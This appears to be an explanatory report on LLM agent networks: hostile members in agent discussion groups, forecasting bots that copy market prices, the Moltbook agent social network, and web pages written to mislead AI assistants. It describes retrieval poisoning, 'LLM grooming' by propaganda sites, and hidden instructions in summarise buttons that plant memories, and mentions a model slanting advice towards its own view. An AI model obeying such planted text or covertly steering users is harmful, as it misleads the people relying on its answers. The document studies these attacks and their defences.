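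The groups had seven members and exchanged answers for six rounds, with F set to 3. The table shows how often the majority of the non-hostile members was right on mathematics problems. The ranges cover different networks.

| Main models | Hostile members | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring answers oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2024 | 1 of 7 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2025 | 1 of 7 | 0% | 77–83% |
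| GPT-4o mini, 2024 (30 problems) | 3 of 7 | 50–60% | 83–93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 3 of 7 | 10% | 93% |

Three of seven is 43%, more than the one-third limit for Byzantine agents without signatures. The results don't contradict that limit, which applies to guaranteeing that honest members always reach the same decision, whatever the others do. These tests measured average accuracy against one fixed kind of attack, on problems where a member can check an answer by doing the mathematics. Hostile agents that wrote persuasive wrong proofs might have done more damage.

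The networks were fully connected, random, or sparse but specially designed. All of them met the robustness condition that Lee and colleagues derived, and accuracy was similar across them. The tests therefore don't show what happens on a network that fails the condition.

They also don't show that discussion is worthwhile. In the seven-member GPT-5.6 Sol groups, all four honest members solved every problem before they talked, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the honest majority was right 93% of the time. The filter prevented most of the harm, but a vote would have avoided all of it and used seven calls to a language model per problem instead of 91.

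Discussion did help weaker members. On another set of 500 problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 42–44% to 55–60% when agents scored the answers themselves, though a vote could have worked as well for the whole group.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a method in which some agents write answers and others score them on five criteria, with no discussion among the agents. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the scores is smallest. With a single criterion, this would be the ordinary median.

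Suppose three honest evaluators give a good answer 16, 17 and 18 out of 20 and a bad one 4, 5 and 6. Two hostile evaluators give the good answer 0 and the bad one 20. The bad answer then has the higher mean score, 11 against 10.2, but the good one has the higher median, 16 against 6. Taking the median works as long as fewer than half of the evaluators are hostile.

In tests with models from 2024 and 2025, hostile writers inserted advertisements and changed numbers in their answers, and hostile evaluators gave those answers full marks. Jo and Park report that the method, which uses the median of the evaluators' scores, tolerated the hostile writers and evaluators and chose better answers. Lee and colleagues object that it breaks down easily when honest evaluators' scores vary widely, and that every evaluator must receive every answer. The median also doesn't protect against a mistake that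 most honest evaluators share.

### Telling error, instruction and incentive apart

To test whether false reports were errors, Hasani Balyani and colleagues included a bias of zero, which removed the motive to exaggerate. Every model then reported the number exactly, so the exaggeration at other values was not a failure to read or copy it. Changing the instructions while keeping the payoffs the same made little difference, but changing the payoffs while keeping the instructions the same made a large one. Theirs is the only design here that separates the effects of error, instructions and payoffs.

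| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Causes it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Bias, including zero, and wording | All three |
| Lei and colleagues | Market rules | Incentive from the rest |
| Shi and colleagues | Who gains from a broken promise | Incentive from error, in part |
| Lee and colleagues | Number of weak and hostile members | Error from instruction |

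Even in the best of these designs, the language model never receives any money, so its incentive is a sentence in its instructions. An agent that adds b because its prompt describes a payoff may be treating that description as an order. Changing the size of the payoff shows that the model responds to the numbers, but not that it would pursue a gain its prompt didn't mention.

Lee and colleagues' tests also suggest a way for group members to spot a hostile agent themselves. A weak but honest member often changes its answer after seeing a better one, while the hostile members in the tests never did. An agent that keeps repeating a refuted claim is therefore more suspect than one that was wrong once. However, a hostile agent could learn to concede small points, and an honest one may be stubborn.

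Some slanted reports fit none of the three causes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives examples in which a language model answered two users who leaned opposite ways on a question. Both received advice that looked even-handed but pushed them towards the side the model chose when it had to pick one. Nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, and it gained nothing by doing so. A listener could find such a slant by asking the same question from both sides and comparing the answers, but not by removing the payoff or checking individual facts.

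## Forecasting systems that read news and market prices

Researchers chose what each agent would know in the experiments above, but a forecasting bot has to find its own evidence. The bot reads a question about the future, such as whether a company will file to go public by March, searches for news and reports a probability. Its forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but the score doesn't show where the bot got its information, because a bot that copied a market price can score as well as one that found out something new.

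### How a forecasting bot works

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots that differ mainly in which language model they use. Each bot searches the internet and gives the results to the model along with the question. It prompts the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be yes or no. The model makes five forecasts this way, and the bot submits a combination of them.

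The strongest bots do more at each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes a system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots, queries several news and search services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Some bots also look up similar questions on other forecasting sites, or the price in a prediction market.

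### Which steps mattered

*Automated Oracle* reports that search greatly improved the forecasts of a system called AIA Forecaster on questions from live markets. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the system did worse than that without search. Some of the improvement may have come from finding the market prices themselves, or articles that quoted them.

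The choice of search service makes little difference. Metaculus compared services over three seasons in 2025, and none had a consistent advantage. In spring 2026 it ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. On a scale where the average competitor scores zero, the best service averaged 3.5 points per question and the second best 3.2, with margins of error of several points. This may be because the services find much the same articles.

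The amount of reasoning the model did made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in this respect, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it averaged 11.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the other bot.

What developers build around a model matters more now that strong models are common. Metaculus's best simple bot finished second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, while its best one in spring 2026 finished 18th of 173.

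Metaculus also surveys bot makers about their methods and compares their answers with their bots' scores. The table shows some correlations from two of these surveys.

| Feature of the bot | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Time spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Limits on how extreme a forecast can be | 0.48 (prizewinners only) | −0.03 |
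| Explicit calculation of how often similar events happen | 0.38 (prizewinners only) | 0.02 |

The surveys measured performance in slightly different ways, but useful advice should not stop working within two seasons. In the spring survey, Metaculus tested whether 33 features of about 40 bots correlated with performance. Four had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Checking similar questions or prediction markets had the second-highest correlation, at 0.34. This is weak evidence that bots gain from consulting other forecasters, because makers who include these checks may also be more careful in other ways.

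### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has compared teams of ten bots with teams of ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. It selects the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the selection doesn't favour bots that were lucky on the questions both teams answer.

For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, so one extreme forecast has little effect. For a question with several options, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become 56%, 33% and 11%. For a numerical question, it averages the members' probability distributions.

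If the bots gave probability p to what actually happened and the professionals gave it q, the bots' score is

100 ln(p/q).

Suppose the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event and the professionals forecast 75%. If the event happens, the bots score −22. If it doesn't, they score +47, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it only 25%. These scores equal the payments a trader would receive in the earlier market with b = 100 for moving the price from the professionals' forecast to the bots'.

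| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A year later the gap had almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so it was not statistically significant. The last interval in the table is derived from that p-value and is consistent with a modest lead for either group.

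In Metaculus's spring tournament, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, although the two teams were nearly level. This may be because the professionals had better conditions for pooling what they knew. They had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Each professional's forecast probably already included what the others had found, so combining the professionals' forecasts added less than combining those of the bots, which had worked separately.

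Combining more bots helped only up to a point. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Unlike the voters in Condorcet's theorem, these bots differ widely in skill, and the median of a large team is close to the forecast of a mediocre bot.

The two teams could also have tied while relying on different evidence. If so, a combination of their forecasts would be more accurate than either one. Scoring the combined forecast would show how much each team could learn from the other.

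The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest on 20 August. When that contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and AFP noted that no AI had won before. With so few questions and so many entrants, luck plays a large part in who wins. The Cup results also suggest that bots have caught up, but the comparison of teams is better evidence.

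### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, the first time the institute had seen this from an AI. The p-values for a difference between the superforecasters and the leading systems, from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. These differences are not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

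Eight days later Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. The human forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems had also answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

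Good Judgment also objected that models could copy the recent market prices that come with ForecastBench's market questions. An earlier analysis by the institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw, which suggests that the model mostly repeated them.

In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* how well a forecaster would do by submitting the market price unchanged. The table uses ForecastBench's index for market questions, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100.

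| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the question | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days later | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus calls this the price that entrants were given, but the test uses the price on the due date. That price is harder to beat because it is ten days newer than the one in the question, although a bot with a search tool could have looked it up. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the older price.

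Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the market in tests without the correction. Dominus argues that these tests deserve some weight because other people had singled out both beforehand. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard. The institute singled out Cassi because of its high score, and many of the questions behind that score probably counted again in August. But the superforecasters' lead rests on only 57 questions.

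### Knowledge taken from a price and knowledge added to it

The baseline models gained about 16 points from seeing the market price. This knowledge came from an institution, the market, since without the price the models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They still did about three points worse than if they had copied the price, so their departures from it did more harm than good. These models had no access to news, so they had little to add.

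A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Suppose a price and a forecast estimate the same quantity with independent errors, and their mean squared errors are 3 and 6. A weighted average that gives the price two-thirds of the weight has a mean squared error of 2, which is lower than either. But a bot that was given the price could have computed this average itself. If its forecast was still less accurate than the price, it either had no useful information to add or gave its own estimate too much weight.

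The index therefore measures what a forecaster knows from all sources, and the difference from the price measures what the forecaster added after seeing the price. Metaculus's comparison, like the index, measures knowledge from all sources. The bots could not copy the professionals, but they could read about market prices and other people's forecasts elsewhere, so a tie with the professionals doesn't show that the bots would improve a market.

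A forecast can also be close to the market price without being copied from it. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On such questions, two forecasters who have read the same news will give nearly the same answer, even if neither has seen the other's.

Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system matched the market on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. For the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". It was therefore using information from the market, and there is no sign that it had any to add.

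Market prices leave room for improvement. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters' forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, on the day before the election. Over 16 races the superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101, counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. Good Judgment has an interest in this result, and about two-fifths of the gap came from one close race in Iowa. The races were not independent, because an error about the national mood affects all of them.

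### AI agents in live markets

By September 2026, AI agents were also trading in live prediction markets at the brokerage Public and the exchange Kalshi. An agent that trades on new evidence moves the price towards the truth, which benefits everyone who reads the price. But agents can make money without knowing anything about the event.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 55 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 42 cents. An agent that buys both pays 97 cents and is sure to receive $1. Its trades make the two prices more consistent but add no new evidence to the market. Oriol Saguillo and co-authors estimated in 2025 that traders had made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year from inconsistencies like this. Agents can also profit from speed alone, as traders did in the races on stock exchanges described earlier.

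Profits are weak evidence that agents make prices more informative. Astral Codex Ten mentions a founder's claim to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. Even if the claim is accurate, it may not be representative, because people with losing agents have less reason to talk about them. A better test would be to admit agents to some markets chosen at random and compare prices there with prices in the other markets at a fixed time before each event.

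EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. But a market can match event rates with very little information. If 30% of events happen and the price is always 30 cents, the price matches the event rate but doesn't show which events are more likely.

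### Manipulation

Better-informed traders can make money by trading against a manipulator, so they have a reason to correct the price. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders for pushing the price up. Prices were no less accurate, because the other traders expected the manipulation and traded against it.

Market prices can be slow to correct when few people are paying attention. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested this in 2025 by making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects on prices faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, or if another source published probabilities for the same event.

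Forecasting bots could provide an outside check on prices in thousands of small markets, but only if they form their own estimates. Bots that copy the market price would make manipulation more rewarding, because one distorted price would reappear in many forecasts that look independent. A manipulator could also plant false news pages for the bots to find.

Even large losses don't prove that a trader was manipulating a price. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that one trader on the Intrade market placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election. The trader may have wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger or may simply have expected him to win, and the trades would have been the same in either case.

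### Insiders whose trades reveal secrets

In January 2026 a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. The timing led many people to suspect that the trader knew about the operation in advance.

Other agents can learn a lot from such trades. Suppose the price implies a 10% chance of an event, and a burst of large bets is five times as likely if somebody knows that the event is coming. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, so an agent that sees the bets should raise its estimate to 36%. If the event is a secret military operation, the target can make the same calculation.

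Insiders make the price more accurate when they trade, but they can reduce how much information other traders contribute. Traders trade less when they fear the other side already knows the answer, and research earns less when an insider can take the profit first. Some insiders can also influence the event they bet on. And if agents learn to follow sudden large bets, a manipulator can place one to make them push the price further.

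### If most agents copy the price

Copying the market price takes little effort and often gives a good forecast. An agent that submitted the market price as its forecast on ForecastBench would have matched or beaten three-quarters of the leaderboard without reading any news. But if every agent did this, the price would reflect only what the remaining traders knew.

Copies can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an event starts at even odds and one trader's evidence moves the price to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Five bots then publish the price as their own forecasts. A reader who treats the price and the five forecasts as six independent findings would multiply the starting odds by 1.5 six times and conclude that the event is 92% likely. If that reader then trades, the price rises even though nobody has learned anything since the first trade.

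Trading partly limits this problem. When few agents do research, prices contain more mistakes and research becomes more profitable, by the same logic as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. A bot paid by users who want a plausible forecast does not have this incentive to do research, because a copied price serves those users nearly as well as a researched forecast.

An operator who wants new information can pay forecasters only for improving on the market price, as a market scoring rule does. The operator can also collect forecasts before showing the price, as Metaculus did when it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Hiding a public price is hard because any bot can look it up. A bot that can't see the price also can't use it to tell which questions the market has already settled and where more research would be most useful.

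Of the 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts with enough settled market questions, only 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Most of the others would have scored better if they had stayed closer to the price, so copying it was not the entrants' main weakness.

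## Open agent networks and web pages written to mislead AI

The forecasting bots described above mostly read pages that people wrote for other people. Agents can also read pages written to change what AI systems tell their users, and posts by other agents. The largest public source of agents' posts is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

### How Moltbook works

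Moltbook is modelled on the discussion site Reddit. As De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) explain in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, an agent posts in a topic community called a submolt, and other agents comment on it and vote it up or down. The feed can rank posts by votes. People may read the site, but only agents are supposed to post.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works on the agent owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joined Moltbook by sending a single automated request, and its owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. From early February, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it, looking at the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. The checklist did not include voting.

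Moltbook could not verify that an agent had written a post, and anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. Early in February the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found about 107,000 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to just one. They counted through March and left out agents with no linked account, so their figure doesn't contradict Wiz's.

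Meta agreed in March to buy Moltbook and take on its team, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell by more than 90%. In early October agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day.

### Attention and replies

A small share of accounts received most of the attention. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used 20,040 posts from the first 12 days to measure inequality between accounts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have equal shares and close to 1 if one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that a tenth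 of the agents drew nearly half of the incoming interactions in a snapshot of 17,417 agents taken on 2 February.

High comment counts did not necessarily mean that many agents had found a post useful. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written almost a third of the comments in a two-week sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script.

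Votes were no better a guide to quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days and found that 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. A post's upvotes barely correlated with its length or whether it contained a link, though both are crude measures of quality.

Agents rarely talked to each other for long. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.55 million comments from the first three weeks. About 93% replied to a post rather than to another comment, compared with 50–70% on Reddit. The figure may be somewhat too high for the busiest posts, because the researchers could retrieve only the first 100 comments on each.

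Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in those discussions. When one agent responded to another, the second responded to the first in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. A text classifier labeled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to what they responded to, and only 0.01% as disagreeing.

Agents also asked few questions, about one for every nine statements in Chen and colleagues' sample. In the earlier discussion experiments, the groups that pooled their facts best had members that asked for missing information, so asking so few questions probably limited what Moltbook's agents could learn from each other.

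### Interaction without influence

An agent could still learn from posts without replying to them, so Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' later posts changed after the agents received votes or commented on other posts. The researchers used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar lists.

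One test of whether agents learned from votes divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches, for example of ten, and compared each batch with the most and least popular posts in the batch before. If agents learned from votes, their new posts should become more like the popular ones and less like the unpopular ones. The average shift was about zero. The results were almost the same when the scores were shuffled at random, which removed any real connection between votes and content.

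To study the effect of commenting, they compared an agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post, using, for example, 20 posts on each side. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence". The tests cover only what agents posted next, so an agent that read a warning and deleted a dangerous file would count as uninfluenced if it went on posting about the same topics. An average near zero could also hide a few agents that changed a lot. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents did shift towards content that won upvotes.

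Agents responded more clearly to the platform than to each other. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist that agents fetched, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by 48%. Editing one file could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once, whether or not they read each other's posts.

### Patterns like those of human communities

De Marzo and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents over eight months, and found several patterns familiar from human communities. Most posts got little response, while a few got an enormous one. Interest in a post also faded at a similar rate to that on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

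They also found more back-and-forth than the other studies suggest. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13% consisted entirely of direct responses to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the share at 85.6%, but they counted every post with at least one comment, and a discussion with a single comment can't contain a reply to another comment. Even in the larger discussions, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments, regardless of how many agents took part.

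On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

These similarities are compatible with the finding that agents had little influence on each other. A feed that puts new and popular posts first could make a few posts hugely successful and cause a quick loss of interest, even if agents commented on the posts they saw without being influenced by them.

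### Who wrote the best-known posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared hostility to humanity. Li argues that people were behind most of this. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular times. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

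Li traced six well-known themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the six had a usable timing record. If four accounts were picked at random from the whole sample, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous, judged by timing.

Irregular timing may not indicate a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts posted or commented irregularly, often several times within a second, and took this as a sign of automation. Li's main check on the method was to see which agents returned first after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. But Li reports the result inconsistently, saying in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did.

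Other evidence of human involvement is more direct. Li cites a 404 Media investigation, which found that the breach had let people post as any agent. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Another of the six themes, agents' affectionate talk of "my human", echoed wording in Moltbook's instructions. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours.

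People clearly shaped some famous posts, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many they shaped overall. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) used posting patterns and profile disclosures to estimate that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. Price and colleagues concluded that public records can't separate an owner's prompting from an agent's own choices. The same text could come from an agent acting alone, an agent following its owner's orders, or the owner typing it.

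### Whether agents learned anything true

None of these studies shows an agent learning something true from Moltbook. The closest case is a post warning about skills, the add-on files that give OpenClaw agents new abilities. Its author reported that another agent had scanned 286 skills and found one that posed as a weather service and stole passwords and access keys. The post received 4,936 upvotes and more than 112,000 comments. If the report was accurate, it was the kind of private signal that other agents needed, but nobody measured how many of them checked their files or removed the skill.

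In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, two researchers classified 138 comments from five discussions by hand. About 12% (roughly 17 comments) described applying or saving what the post had taught, as in "Saving this to my local learnings". A language model can write such a sentence without saving anything. Both papers by this group leave open whether agents learned.

Agents would also have had trouble checking what they read. Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted, 48% led to ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, and less than 0.2% led to Wikipedia or the research archive arXiv.

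There is no clear evidence that agents absorbed falsehoods from each other either. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts and labelled 1% as political propaganda. Ten agents wrote 24% of the propaganda posts. Of the comments on propaganda posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, so agents rarely repeated the message. An agent may still have believed a post it never commented on.

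### From Moltbook to future models

Developers train language models on text from the web, so Moltbook's posts could affect models that never visit the site. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Before this training, the model answered 36.6% of the questions correctly.

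| Extra training text | Light training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Training on text written by agents made models less truthful, but training on an equal amount of Reddit text (second row) reduced truthfulness about as much, so most of the loss probably comes from training on forum posts of any kind.

### How a page reaches an assistant's answer

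A page can affect an answer much sooner if the assistant searches the web. Like a forecasting bot, the assistant gets pages from a search service, usually those that best match the question, and gives their text to its model.

Somebody who wants to change a model's answer can therefore write a page that closely matches the expected question. In 2024, Wei Zou and co-authors added only five texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They designed each text to match the question and support the false answer.

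Language models often evaluate web pages poorly. In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

### Audits of the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers and are awkward to use, so the group suggested that the network might be aimed at programs that collect text for AI. The group and others call this strategy "LLM grooming", but they infer the motive from how the sites look.

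In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. NewsGuard presented each claim in three ways: in a neutral question, in a question that assumed the claim was true, and in a request from someone who wanted to spread it.

| Chatbots' response | Share of 450 answers |
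|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% |
| Corrected it | 48.2% |
| Gave no answer | 18.2% |

Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim and 56 linked to a Pravda article. At least 95 of the false answers therefore did not link to a Pravda article. The chatbots may have taken those claims from other sites, their training data or the question itself.

Maxim Alyukov and co-authors disputed the grooming explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions and collected 416 answers. About 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly where reliable pages were scarce, a situation researchers call a data void.

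The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33.6% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim or asked for help spreading it. Wording also affected the results of a third audit, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published in October 2025. The institute put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages and counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources. These sources appeared in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones. None of the three audits used a random sample of the questions people really ask, so none measures the rate that ordinary users face.

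The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist can look for a data void and fill it, and the assistant will then cite the propagandist because nobody else has written on the subject. But the finding by Alyukov and co-authors suggests that flooding the web would achieve little on subjects that reliable sources cover well.

### Pages written to win recommendations

Companies have a more ordinary reason to write for AI, since an assistant's recommendation can bring in customers. In 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors found that adding quotations, statistics and references to a page increased its prominence in AI-written answers by up to 40%. These additions help readers if they are accurate, but they increase prominence by changing how the page looks to a model, so a made-up statistic may work as well as a real one.

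In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not present it as true. This was a single demonstration, and the subject was a data void because nobody else had covered it. A small company's product can also be in a data void if the company wrote the only pages about it.

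Microsoft reported in the same month that some website buttons offering to summarise the page with AI also passed the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If an assistant stores the instruction in its memory, one click could affect later answers on other subjects. The count does not measure how often this works.

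Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that manipulative text could make AI search tools favour one product over its competitors. They described the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller has a reason to manipulate the answers, but if all of them do, nobody gains a lasting advantage and the answers become worse for everybody.

### Ranking sources and signing pages

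An assistant can give less weight to pages from doubtful sources. Boyi Deng and co-authors tested this in 2024 by giving each document a credibility score and reducing the model's attention to documents with low scores. This improved performance by more than 20% when some documents contained misinformation. The method depends on good scores, which are hardest to obtain for new or obscure sites. Strict ranking by credibility would also hide an unknown site that was the first to report something true.

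Another defence limits how much any one page can influence the answer. In 2024, Chong Xiang and co-authors proposed that a model should answer from each page separately and then combine the answers. If one page in ten is false, it gets one vote in ten, however persuasive its text. But if a network of copied sites supplies eight of the ten pages, the false answer wins by eight votes to two. Counting all sites with the same owner as one vote would help, but the owner can hide the connection, as in any Sybil attack.

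Signed provenance could make such connections easier to see. A publisher attaches a digital signature to its work, and software can check who signed it and whether anybody has altered it since. The best-known standard, C2PA, is used mostly for images and video. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA label to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. A signature therefore helps only if every site that passes the file on preserves it and the reader's software checks it. Signatures also would not stop the Pravda sites, which could sign their own articles.

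### What the assistant would have said otherwise

A citation shows that an assistant retrieved a page, but not that the page changed its answer. The assistant might have made the same claim from its training or from another source. The company that runs the assistant could find out by asking the same question many times with the page in the search results and many times without it. Outside auditors usually can't do this because they don't control the search.

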